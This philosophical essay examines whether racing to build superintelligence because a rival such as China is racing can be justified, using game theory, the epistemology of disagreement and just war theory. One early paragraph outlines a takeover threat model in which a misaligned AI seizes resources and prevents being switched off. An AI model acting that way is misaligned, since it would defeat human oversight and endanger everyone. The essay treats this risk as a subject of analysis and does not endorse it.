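# The symmetry objection to racing for advanced AI because a rival is racing

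## The lesser-evil argument for racing and the objection from symmetry

Many people who work on artificial intelligence believe that its most advanced forms could cause a catastrophe. Some of them still argue for building these forms quickly, because someone worse would otherwise build them first. In American debate, that rival is usually China. Philosophers call this reasoning a lesser-evil justification, the claim that a harmful or risky act is permissible because it prevents a sufficiently greater harm. Critics respond with the symmetry objection, which is that the rival can reason the same way, so each side ends up citing the other's haste to justify its own.

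In this debate, racing means developing advanced AI faster and less cautiously than one would if no rival were developing it. A company that would build at full speed even without competitors is not racing in this sense, nor is a government that tries to stay ahead only by holding its rival back.

The race is to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. They also explain why the step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. AI that can do AI research can help to build better AI, which does the research better still. A fast version of this loop would be an "intelligence explosion". Whoever came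 out ahead might have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined that term in 2014. Mateusz, a writer at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, quotes his definition, which ends with "complete world domination".

The fear of catastrophe comes largely from how developers train these systems. Rendall and colleagues explain that developers reward the behaviour they want but learn little from this about why a system behaves as it does. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and quite different behaviour afterwards. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a capable enough system with the wrong goal might take control from people without bearing them any ill will. The likelihood of this is disputed. Dario Amodei, who runs the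 AI company Anthropic, denies that it is inevitable or even probable from first principles, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he calls it a real risk "with a measurable probability of happening".

### The case as its advocates make it

The argument became prominent in 2024. Mateusz attributes its spread mainly to an essay by Amodei and the series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner made his case for racing in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* (June 2024).

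Aschenbrenner begins with military power. In the Gulf War, a coalition with a technological lead of twenty to thirty years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a hundred-hour ground campaign, with 292 coalition dead. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, because billions of automated scientists would do decades of weapons research in a few years. Such a lead might even let the country that held it find and disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could launch them.

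He argues that China could be the one to get it. When he wrote, Chinese models were at best level with those of second-tier American laboratories. But he expected the Chinese government to recognise the importance of AGI, build power supply for data centres faster than the United States could, and steal the algorithms from American laboratories, whose security he thought trivial to defeat. He accepted that the Chinese government might be incompetent or might stifle its own AI industry with regulation, but he would not count on it and wanted American policy to assume "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort".

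He thinks a Chinese victory would be a new kind of disaster. No past dictatorship was permanent, because coups and rebellions were always possible. A ruler whose army and police were perfectly obedient machines would not have to fear either, and could stay in power permanently.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that racing is dangerous, but he thinks the United States can reduce the danger by widening its lead. The worst case he describes is a tight race in which democracies and dictatorships rush through an intelligence explosion and drop all caution, each "fearing the other getting superintelligence first". With a lead of two months, he writes, the United States would have no margin for safety. With a lead of two years, it could use part of that time to make its systems trustworthy, and could offer China a settlement once China knew that it had lost.

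Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes a more guarded version of the case. The company argues that repression has always depended on human enforcers and that powerful AI could remove that dependence, so democracies must lead. It favors tighter export controls on chips, action against Chinese firms that copy American models by harvesting their output, and faster adoption of AI in democracies. It hopes the first two measures could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the firms that these measures would hold back. The company also objects to the word "race", because a race has a finish line and this contest may not. Most of this is an argument for being ahead, and a reader could accept it without accepting any argument for haste.

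By September 2026 Amodei himself was calling for slower progress, but he still describes the old dilemma in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Not building the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers, he writes, while building it "too fast is reckless". Laurie Chen (2026) reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* that he told an interviewer the "toughest dilemma" for his proposal would arise if China chose not to slow down too.

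### Five premises

None of these texts lays the reasoning out step by step. In general terms, with "we" standing for whichever side is speaking, it goes like this:

1. The rival will race whatever we do.
2. The rival's winning would be much worse than ours.
3. Our racing makes the rival's winning much less likely.
4. The danger our racing adds is smaller than the harm it averts.
5. No less dangerous course would do as well.

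Therefore we may race.

Premise 1 of this racing argument is a stronger claim than it looks, because it is about what the rival would do in circumstances that may never arise. Proof that China is racing today would not establish the premise, since China might be racing only because the United States is. Evidence that China is not racing today would not refute it either, if China would start for its own reasons once the stakes became plain, as Aschenbrenner expected. Mateusz notes that some advocates think racing is worthwhile even if it provokes China, but that more of them claim China would race anyway. The second view is more convenient for advocates, because if it is true they don't have to weigh the risk of provoking China.

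"Worse" in premise 2 could mean worse for us or worse for everyone. Aschenbrenner means worse for everyone. He says he does not know what the right values are, and favours democracy because it lets people experiment and correct their errors. Anthropic adds a concern about carelessness, noting that as of 2025 only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. Critics dispute the premise. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a critique of Amodei, argues that authoritarian rule is an internal characteristic of a country, and that anyone assessing a threat to others should ask whether the country is aggressive. Rendall and colleagues observe that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. And if neither side can control what it builds, it hardly matters who wins. One critic whom Mateusz quotes calls such a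 contest a "suicide race", in which both parties lose massively if either crosses the finish line.

Premise 3 holds only if speed produces a lead and the lead produces something worth having. Aschenbrenner's own account casts doubt on the first step. If Chinese spies can steal American algorithms, American progress also speeds up China, which is why he wants the laboratories locked down at once. On the second step, Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted there. If superintelligence gives one side a large but not decisive advantage, the race might end with two heavily armed rivals and no winner. Stefan Bauschard (2026) raises the same doubt in *The Race to What?*, asking which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last.

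The weighing happens in premise 4, and a little algebra shows what it involves. Let *p* be the probability that the rival wins if we hold back, and *q* the lower probability that it wins if we race. Let *L* be how much worse the rival's winning would be than ours. Let *r* be the extra probability of catastrophe that our racing brings, and *C* the cost of that catastrophe. Premise 4 is then true, roughly, when

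*r* × *C* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*

Suppose, for illustration, that racing cuts the rival's chance of winning from 40 to 20 per cent, and that the rival's victory would be half as bad as human extinction. The right-hand side is then a tenth as bad as extinction, so racing could add up to ten percentage points of extinction risk and still pass. If the rival's victory would be only a hundredth as bad as extinction, the limit drops to a fifth of one percentage point. The result depends almost entirely on *L*, which nobody can measure and which frightened people will tend to set high. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials who think in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind. It is also easy to underestimate *r*, which has to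 cover everything that our racing sets off, including any precautions the rival drops to keep up and any war that starts because one side would rather attack than lose.

Even if the sum favours racing, premise 5 must also hold. Someone who could prevent the greater harm at less risk to others has no lesser-evil justification for the riskier way. The obvious alternative is a safety treaty, which Aschenbrenner calls "fanciful". He contrasts it with the arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so that a cheat stood to gain little. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, each side would know that a secret crash programme might win everything. That is a serious argument against relying on a treaty, but treaties are not the only alternative. If the chip controls that Anthropic favours would secure the lead by themselves, premise 5 is false and the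 lesser-evil case for cutting corners fails, even for people who fear a Chinese victory.

### The mirror argument

No country's name appears in the five premises. An American reader supplies "the United States" for "we" and "China" for "the rival" without noticing. Exchange the names, and the result is the mirror argument:

1. The United States will race whatever China does.
2. An American victory would be much worse than a Chinese one.
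3. China's racing makes an American victory much less likely.
4. The danger China's racing adds is smaller than the harm it averts.
5. No less dangerous course would do as well.

Therefore China may race.

A Chinese official could defend this argument largely from American sources. For the opening premise, the official could cite President Trump's remark, reported by Chen, that "whoever wins AI wins", and the congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. For premise 2, the official could cite Aschenbrenner, who looks forward to an American lead so great that China's "only option is to come to the table". He would have the United States offer a guarantee of non-interference in return, but China would have to trust a country that could by then disarm it. The official could also use his case against treaties for premise 5, since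 if an agreement is too unstable for Washington to rely on, Beijing can't rely on it either.

The mirror argument may still be much weaker than the original. Exchanging the names keeps the argument's form but can change whether its premises are true. Anyone who thinks the Chinese government would put superintelligence to far worse use than the American government would will accept premise 2 in the original and reject it in the mirror. The objection also doesn't depend on Chinese leaders actually reasoning this way. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it meant to beat the United States to superintelligence. The symmetry objection is that China's leaders could use the mirror argument, and that this counts against the American original.

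### Three forms of the objection

"Counts against" is vague, and an objector could mean any of three things by it.

One version of the objection is that the racing argument is unsound, meaning that either a premise is false or the conclusion does not follow. The existence of a mirror argument does not establish this on its own, because a sound argument and an unsound one can have the same form. The objector also needs either some reason to think that the two arguments are either both sound or both unsound and that they cannot both be sound, or a specific premise that swapping the names shows to be false. That might be premise 1, if each side is racing only because the other is, or premise 2, if "much worse" turns out to mean only "much worse for us".

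Another complaint is about the general rule behind the racing argument. A government that accepts the argument for itself seems to commit itself to such a rule, perhaps that a state may race whenever it has good grounds to believe the five premises in its own case. China could invoke that rule, and so could any other state with a rival and enough chips. The objector claims that a rule with these results is unacceptable. To support this claim, the objector has to show that permission for one state does bring permission for the rest, and that the world would go worse under this rule than under one that forbade racing. The objector also has to explain why a state should follow the stricter rule when its rival will ignore it. The complaint would survive even if all five premises were true, because a president who was right about every one of them might still dread a world in which all states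 reasoned as he did.

The remaining form of the objection concerns the effects of acting on the argument. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to the essay series, calls his narrative "performative" because it makes the dangerous world he claims only to describe more likely. Mateusz thinks that the commission's Manhattan Project, if Congress funded it, could trigger the arms race that the commission believed it was answering. Rendall and colleagues likewise suggest that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if American talk of a race takes hold. This is a causal claim, so the objector needs evidence that racing by one side, or loud talk of it, makes the other race harder than it otherwise would, and that the two efforts together bring on what both sides feared, whether that is domination by the enemy or a machine that nobody controls. If the rival would have raced just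 as hard regardless, the charge of provocation fails. Advocates who insist on premise 1 are therefore already answering this form of the objection.

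## Whether an argument fails because the rival can make it too

Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound when it is valid and its premises are also true. Validity depends only on form, so swapping two names can't affect it. Soundness also depends on the facts, which may differ between the two sides. Suppose two drivers want the same parking space and each says, "I was here first, so the space is mine." The arguments have the same form, but at most one is sound, and if one driver did arrive first, that driver's argument is no weaker because the other can make it too.

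The racing argument and the rival's version of it might both be sound. "The United States may race" and "China may race" are compatible claims, just as two companies may both bid for a contract that only one can win. The symmetry refutes the American argument only if swapping the two countries' names reveals a false premise.

### Premises that both sides can share

Premise 3, that our racing makes the rival much less likely to win, can be true for both sides at once. Suppose each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning if both race or neither does, and a side that races alone has an 80 per cent chance. Either side can then cut a racing rival's chance from 80 to 50 per cent by racing too. If both race, their chances are the same as if neither had, but the danger is greater. Each side was still right about the effect of its own racing, given that the other was racing.

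*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a related result with a mathematical model of firms deciding when to invest in AGI. In part of the model, called the "suicide region", competition pushes firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though their projected returns are negative. This happens because the winner takes nearly all of the prize while everyone shares the risk of catastrophe. Two rivals can therefore both have a strong incentive to race, but that incentive alone doesn't make racing permissible for either of them.

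Premise 5, that no safer course would work as well, can be true for one side and false for the other. A workable treaty would make it false for both, since a treaty needs two parties. But because the United States and its allies dominate the supply of advanced chips, the chip controls that Anthropic favours might give the United States a safer alternative to racing and leave China with none. On this premise, China's mirror argument could then be stronger than the American one.

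All five premises also depend on an assumption that could be false for every country. As *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out, advocates of racing assume that the state that builds AGI will be able to control it and will gain power from it. If that is wrong, premise 2 fails in both arguments, but we can find this out without swapping the countries' names, because a country racing alone would have the same problem.

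### Better for us or better for everyone

Premise 2, that the rival's winning would be much worse than ours, differs from the rest. Suppose both sides rank the outcomes impartially, counting everyone's interests equally. Let *A* be the value of the future after an American victory and *B* its value after a Chinese one. The amount by which the rival's winning would be worse, *L*, is *A* − *B* in the American argument and *B* − *A* in the mirror argument, so it can't be positive in both. A side whose *L* is negative also fails premise 4, because its racing would do harm even without the added danger. So at most one of the two arguments is sound, and the symmetry doesn't show which.

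This reading protects the American argument from the objection that China can make it too, but it leaves the advocate with a lot to prove. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI* that a moral case for one country's racing has to assume that its victory would be much better for the world. They suggest that someone might defend this assumption by arguing that liberal democracies are much less likely to abuse a decisive strategic advantage. The advocate can't consider only what Americans stand to lose, because the interests of 1.4 billion Chinese people also count, as do those of Nigerians and Brazilians, who would share in any catastrophe without having joined the race. The advocate also has to compare the victories that are likely, which on the American side means victory under whatever government is in office at the time.

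Alternatively, each side can rank the outcomes by its own interests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum focus on this version because it assumes less. A rival with a decisive strategic advantage would gravely threaten national security whatever its values, so the United States and China can each be right to fear the other's victory.

That makes premise 2 easy to establish, but the advocate can no longer justify racing as the lesser evil. A harm isn't greater just because it falls on us, and Americans are only about 4 per cent of the people whom an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger. The advocate also can't call China's racing wrong, only regret it, because if national interest permits the United States to race, it permits China to race too.

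Perhaps a government may favour its own citizens somewhat without ignoring everyone else. Suppose each government adds a bonus, *S*, to any outcome in which its own side wins. The United States then values its own victory above China's by *L* + *S*, and China values its own above America's by *S* − *L*. Both numbers are positive only if *L* is between −*S* and *S*, so both sides can be right about premise 2 only if *L*, the impartial difference between their victories, is fairly small. An advocate who needs the bonus therefore concedes that it doesn't matter very much to the world as a whole who wins. Advocates who believe, as Aschenbrenner does, that a Chinese victory could bring permanent dictatorship don't need it.

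### If the rival races only because we do

Swapping the countries' names weakens premise 1, that the rival will race whatever we do, more than any other premise. If each country is racing only because the other is, the premise is false in both arguments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and add that a country can influence what its opponent does.

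If Chinese leaders race because the mirror argument persuaded them, they do so partly because they believe the United States will race whatever they do. They would lose that reason if they were convinced that it won't. So the more closely an American thinks Chinese reasoning resembles American reasoning, the less justified that American is in accepting premise 1.

To keep the premise, the advocate needs China to have a motive for racing even if the United States holds back, such as a desire for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the racing view with a table of payoffs in which a country gets 4 points for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Only the order of these numbers matters. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so premise 1 is true for both. But this result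 depends on each country preferring racing alone (4) to mutual restraint (3). If China would rather have both countries develop AI slowly and carefully than win a dangerous race, it will hold back once it is sure the United States will too, and premise 1 is false.

An advocate doesn't need to be certain about this, and the earlier figures show how much the probability matters. Suppose China would definitely respond to an American race by racing too.

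- If China would also race against a restrained United States, American racing cuts the Chinese chance of winning from 80 to 50 per cent, a gain of 30 points.
- If there is only a one-in-five chance that China would do so, its chance of winning under American restraint is 56 per cent (a fifth of 80 plus four-fifths of 50), and racing gains 6 points.
- If China would never race alone, racing gains nothing.

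Meanwhile the danger goes up, since an American race that provokes a Chinese one is responsible for the risks of both.

One reply is that China will act on what it fears, which may have little to do with what the United States does. Even if the United States slowed down, it would still have its laboratories, chips and secrets. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that even experts measure its capabilities imprecisely. A government that can't tell whether its rival has slowed down may well assume that it hasn't. If both governments are in that position, premise 1 is true for both of them after all, even if neither wants to race.

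I think this reply is right about restraint that nobody can see, but it is much less convincing about restraint that a country could demonstrate. If China would race only because it couldn't see that the United States had stopped, showing China that it had stopped might be the less dangerous course that premise 5 rules out, and the advocate has to explain why that wouldn't work.

### The German bomb

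The first atomic bombs are a test of the reply and a hard case for the whole subject. The Allies built the bomb largely because they feared that Germany was building one. A writer in The New York Review of Books argues that they had good reasons for this fear. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission in Germany in December 1938, and there was evidence of German interest in heavy water, which is useful for reactors. The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. In a 1985 essay, quoted in *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005), he wrote that he had convinced himself the Germans would use the bomb unless "we too had the bomb and threatened to retaliate". He never envisaged that the Allies would drop it, even on Germany.

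Germany had no comparable effort. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains that Germany in effect decided not to go ahead. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what resources he would need, Heisenberg named a very small sum, and Speer concluded that the physicists weren't serious. Holloway cites an estimate that the German project employed about 1,000 people altogether.

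Historians disagree about why. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) credits a quiet consensus among German scientists to play down the bomb to keep it from Hitler. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) calls this a self-serving story that captured German physicists came up with in August 1945, after they heard about Hiroshima. Until then, they had believed they were far ahead of the Allies. On either account, Allied conduct had nothing to do with it.

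So Germany held back, and the Allies raced anyway because they didn't know, as the reply predicts. The Soviet case is similar. Accurate reports about a rival had much less effect there than a public demonstration did. According to Holloway, a British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, and nobody there acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the intelligence service, suspected a trap because his British agents' information was too good. Stalin authorised a small project in 1942 but ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima. By 1951 it involved over 600,000 people.

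This does support the reply, but only for secret restraint during a world war. Germany never announced that it had held back, let alone offered to prove it, and no Allied government would have taken its word. The United States and China are at peace, and either could declare a slowdown and invite the other to verify it. We can't learn from the German case how a frightened rival would respond to such an offer.

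#### Justified by the facts or by the evidence

Whether the Allied race was justified depends on what "justified" means. Philosophers call an act justified in the fact-relative sense if it is justified given how things actually are, and in the evidence-relative sense if it is justified given what the agent has reason to believe. If a doctor prescribes a drug that every test shows to be safe, and it kills a patient with an undetectable allergy, the prescription was justified only in the evidence-relative sense. The same is true of the Manhattan Project as a defence against a German bomb. There was no German bomb to deter, but in 1942 the Allies had reason to think there soon would be.

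A justification that depends on evidence can stop holding when the evidence changes. The Federation of American Scientists reports that British atomic scientists knew as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany wouldn't get a bomb. They seem to have made little effort to alert their American colleagues, who did not accept what they were told. Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, quotes Rotblat as saying that he had doubts throughout but "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut". Rotblat resigned at the end of 1944, as soon as he learned that the Germans had given up on a bomb long before.

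Hardly anyone followed Rotblat. CERN Courier calls it remarkable that so few people at the Los Alamos laboratory questioned whether to go on when Germany was close to defeat and Japan was known to lack the resources for a bomb. By then the project had other purposes. According to a profile of Rotblat by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he heard General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, say over dinner in March 1944 that its true purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

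People who act on a justified but mistaken fear are obliged to keep checking it, but a large project under way gives them little incentive to do so. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. That should matter to an American advocate, as the British assessment should have mattered in 1943. The conclusion isn't decisive, because it rests on China's visible behaviour and a secret programme might look the same from outside, but an advocate who relies on the evidence-relative sense can't ignore it.

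The distinction could also revive the symmetry objection. On an impartial scale, premise 2 can't be true for both sides, but each side might have misleading evidence in its own favour, so both could be justified in the evidence-relative sense. Each side would need good reasons for its belief. Sincerity isn't enough, though soldiers on both sides of a war often sincerely believe that their cause is just.

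Suppose a German physicist in 1942 had urged Hitler's government to build the bomb because the Allies would build one whatever Germany did, and because an Allied victory would be much worse than a German one. His version of premise 1 was true, since the Allies went ahead even though Germany held back. His version of premise 2 was false, and anyone who looked honestly at how the regime treated the people in its power had ample evidence of that. The Allies were wrong about what their rival would do but right about which victory would be worse. Their case was weaker because of the true state of the German project, not because a German could have made the same argument.

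### When both sides are equally confident

Most comparisons are less lopsided than that one. An American official and a Chinese official may each be confident, after honest reflection, that their own country's victory would be better for the world. At least one of them is wrong. Philosophers have debated whether learning of such a disagreement should make either person less confident, though their examples usually involve friends rather than enemies.

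On the conciliatory view, an argument often does fail because the rival can make it too. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. They have been right equally often in past disagreements, and neither is especially tired or drunk tonight. Christensen thinks each friend should now regard the two answers as about equally likely. The first friend can't use the answer of $43 as evidence that the other made a mistake, because that calculation is what is in doubt. In *Disagreement as Evidence*, Christensen generalizes this into a principle he calls Independence: when you assess someone else's belief to decide whether to revise your own, you should set aside the reasoning that led you to yours.

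Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a version called the equal weight view. On this view, when you disagree with someone, your confidence that you are right should match what you would have expected, before thinking the question through, given a disagreement in those circumstances. In his supporting example, you and a friend judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the results, and you start out thinking that you are equally good judges. If you could be 70 per cent confident that you were right each time you disagreed, you would end up almost certain that you were the better judge merely by comparing your friend's verdicts with your own, which Elga thinks is absurd.

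Christensen also describes two doctors who study the same patient and the same evidence. One puts the probability of a certain diagnosis at 65 per cent, the other at 35, and the treatment for it is excruciating. Christensen argues that it would be wrong for the first doctor to prescribe the treatment while admitting that the colleague's opinion is just as well supported. A government that races imposes a risk on billions of people on the basis of a disputed judgement. If that is wrong of the doctor, the government has to defend racing by claiming that China's judgement is worse than its own, rather than granting that the two are equally reasonable.

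Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, defends the opposing, steadfast view. He argues that a disagreement between two people need not be symmetrical even if they are equals in evidence, intelligence and freedom from bias. One of them may have weighed the evidence better on this occasion, as one of two equally good chess players may win a particular game. Only the person who weighed it correctly can reasonably stay confident, however similar the situation feels to both. On this view, an American official who has judged the evidence about the two governments correctly need not become less confident because a Chinese official has misjudged it.

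Kelly also argues that actual disagreement matters no more than some merely possible disagreements. If a tyrant killed everyone who held a certain opinion, the arguments for it would be as good as before. This matters when one rival is a one-party state. A censored press can make Chinese opinion look more united than it is, and that apparent unanimity is no evidence about whose victory would be better. The American case also wouldn't improve if no Chinese official had ever thought of the mirror argument. Good reasons that an official could give for it could still weaken the American case, even if nobody had given them.

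Elga's view may not require the two officials to give each other's opinions much weight either. He describes Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. Even when Ann sets aside the abortion question, she doesn't think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about it. If she also sets aside the connected questions, she has no settled opinion about how reliable Beth is. Elga concludes that Ann needn't give Beth's opinion equal weight. American and Chinese officials who disagree about free elections, party rule and the history of Western intervention are in much the same position, so each can discount the other's opinion.

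Christensen isn't sure that this works. If Ann thinks Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments, and thinks people reach correct answers mainly through those qualities, she may have enough to go on after all. The wider debate is unsettled too. *More hope for conciliationism*, which defends the conciliatory view, lists critics who have written its "obituary" or found "no hope" for it. They argue, among other things, that the view undermines itself, because able philosophers reject it and so, by its own standard, its supporters should doubt it.

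Bias is a more serious problem for an advocate of racing than disagreement. Christensen mentions a mother who can't understand why her son isn't first violin in the school orchestra. People who have heard the boy play needn't take her opinion very seriously, because parents tend to overrate their children. People overrate their own countries too, and officials whose careers depend on a programme have a further reason to believe in it. This bias is a reason for doubt even if no rival disagrees. Kelly accepts this kind of reason, since he says that someone who has trouble being objective about their own work has reason to defer to someone who doesn't have that trouble.

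Even a modest loss of confidence would reduce the extra danger that premise 4 allows. If the United States is 90 per cent sure that its victory would be better by *L*, and sees a 10 per cent chance that it would be worse by the same amount, the expected difference is 0.8 × *L*. At 70 per cent it is 0.4 × *L*, and at 50 per cent it is zero. The limit on extra danger shrinks in the same proportion. In the earlier example, where racing could add up to ten percentage points of extinction risk, the limit would fall to eight points, then four, then zero.

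Washington and Beijing both have this handicap, so neither has reason to defer to the other. Well-informed people in countries with less at stake, perhaps Indonesia or Brazil, would be better judges, although they have loyalties of their own. If most of them also thought a Chinese victory would be far worse than an American one, that would support premise 2 better than Americans' own belief in it, however strong. If they thought the two would be about equally bad, an American advocate should be less confident, on Kelly's view as well as Elga's.

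## Just war theory when both sides believe their cause is just

Just war theory, which concerns when states may fight and what they may do while fighting, has long faced the problem of two governments that are each convinced their cause is just. Between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, its main writers disagreed about whether a war could be just on both sides. The distinction between justification and excuse helps explain their disagreement. A person with a justification has done nothing wrong, like a lost hiker who breaks into an empty hut to survive a blizzard. A person with an excuse has done something wrong but doesn't deserve blame for it, like a traveller who takes someone else's suitcase from an airport carousel because it looks exactly like her own. She had no right to the suitcase, so the owner may take it back and bystanders should help him.

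Advocates of racing need a justification, because they are recommending something a government has not yet done. Someone who takes the wrong suitcase by mistake has an excuse, but nobody can decide in advance to make that mistake, so an excuse cannot support a recommendation.

### From Vitoria to Vattel

Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish Dominican friar who taught at Salamanca, developed his theory of just war around 1539, when Spain was conquering the Americas and looking for a legal basis for the conquest (Vyšný 2025, *Ius in bello podľa Francisca de Vitoriu*). He wanted to separate the serious grounds for war from the doubtful ones. He treated a just war as a kind of trial, in which the ruler of the injured side acts as judge and may punish the wrongdoer and take compensation. In his view, the only just cause is an injury the other side has already inflicted, and the ruler must have good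 proof of it.

Vitoria saw just war as a punishment, which requires a guilty party, so he denied that both sides could be in the right. *Political Theory and Jurisprudence in Gentili's De Iure Belli* (Panizza, 2005) quotes his argument that if both had justice on their side, "they cannot lawfully fight each other, either offensively or defensively". He made an exception when one side was wrong about the facts or the law and could not have known better, and called the war just for that side too. But his reason was that its people fought in good faith and so committed no sin, which excuses them without making their cause just.

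Vitoria used an argument much like the symmetry objection to reject the view, held by many writers of his time, that a ruler could justly fight to enlarge his empire. If that were a just cause, he argued, the opposing ruler would have an equally good one. Both sides would be innocent, so neither could lawfully kill the other, and the war would be just even though all the killing in it was unjust. This argument depends on his view that soldiers may kill their enemies only if the enemy's side has done wrong. A critic of racing can't use it unchanged, because a country can build AI quickly without supposing that its rival has done anything wrong.

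Alberico Gentili, an Italian Protestant lawyer who taught at Oxford, rejected the comparison with punishment. In *De Iure Belli* (1588, revised 1598), he defined war as "a just and public contest of arms" and derived the Latin word for war, *bellum*, from *duellum*, a contest between two equals. Since sovereign rulers have no judge above them, he compared war to an undecided lawsuit. A litigant who brings a plausible claim and loses hasn't acted unjustly, and Gentili viewed a ruler who loses a war the same way. He admitted that, under perfect justice, both sides could not be right. But because human beings "see everything dimly", he wrote, a war may count as just on both sides if each has a plausible claim. This is close to what philosophers now call evidence-relative justification.

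Gentili was writing in an age of religious wars, when every party was certain of its cause, and England was at war with Spain. He wanted rules that both armies would have to follow. Panizza notes that Gentili thought one side was sometimes plainly in the wrong, but that the laws of war should still apply to both. Gentili's comparison of war to a lawsuit is weakest on how the dispute ends, because a court decides on the merits, whereas he left the decision to victory, which doesn't depend on who is right. A plausible claim is also a low standard. If it were enough to justify racing, the United States and China could both meet it easily without either showing that its victory would be better for anyone else.

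Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist whose *De Iure Belli ac Pacis* appeared in 1625, was more confident about what people could know. He wanted a system that would let anyone work out what counted as an injury and which side had committed it. He therefore agreed with Vitoria that a war can't be just on both sides, if "just" means that each side has a right to do what it is doing. One side can't have a right to do what the other has a right to prevent. But he thought people fighting for the wrong side might be blameless, since people do many things "without right and yet without guilt". He also allowed that a formally declared war could have some legal effects for both sides, such as ownership of captured goods, whichever was in the right.

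Grotius (Hugo de Groot) also proposed a procedure for cases of real doubt. The section headings in de Groot (1939), *De iure belli ac pacis*, a modern edition of the Latin text, outline it. If the reasons on both sides of a grave question seem equally strong, one should choose the safer course, which is to refrain from war. The parties can settle the matter by talking, by arbitration or even by drawing lots. If neither yet holds the thing in dispute, and the doubt is equal, they should divide it.

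In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss diplomat Emer de Vattel agreed that a war can't really be just on both sides. But nations are equal and independent, so none has the authority to judge another's cause, and he thought that in any doubtful case they should treat both sides' use of arms as lawful in its outward effects. Otherwise, he feared, each ruler would claim all the rights of war for himself and treat the enemy as a gang of robbers, the fighting would become crueller, and no peace would last. Vattel added that this arrangement gives a ruler with a bad cause no true right to fight, only impunity among other people, and that he still has to answer to his conscience.

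Even Gentili and Vattel, the two writers who gave both sides equal standing, accepted that at most one side was fully in the right. An American advocate of racing could learn from them that China's leaders may have the same legal standing as America's, but not whose victory would be better.

### The moral equality of soldiers

The modern law of war follows Vattel in applying the same rules of conduct to an aggressor and its victim. *And Yet It Exists* (2013) defends this principle and argues that treaties and custom firmly support it. Philosophers disagree about whether the moral rules of conduct are also the same for both sides.

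Michael Walzer gave the best-known argument that soldiers on both sides of a war are moral equals, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), though he did not think both sides' causes could be just. *Jus ex Bello and Just War as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, by Anderson, Batkin and Van der Walt, cites the philosopher Igor Primoratz's summary of his position: "There are no wars in which both sides’ causes are just." In his view, political leaders are responsible for starting a war, and soldiers only for how they fight it. Soldiers on both sides threaten each other, and most of them are conscripts or trust their governments. Walzer concluded that they have an equal right to kill one another and an equal duty to spare civilians and prisoners.

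In *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan rejected the view that soldiers on both sides have an equal moral right to kill each other. He argues that people lose their right not to be attacked by being morally responsible for an unjust threat. A bank guard who draws a gun on an armed robber hasn't lost that right, so the robber can't shoot him and plead self-defence. McMahan thinks soldiers defending their country against an unjust invasion are in the guard's position. The invaders do wrong by killing them, even if they obey every rule of conduct in war. Many invaders have a good excuse, because they are young, misinformed or afraid of prison, but their killing is still unjustified. McMahan would nevertheless keep the laws of war the same for both sides for now, since soldiers on each side usually believe their cause is just and there is no impartial court to decide which side is right.

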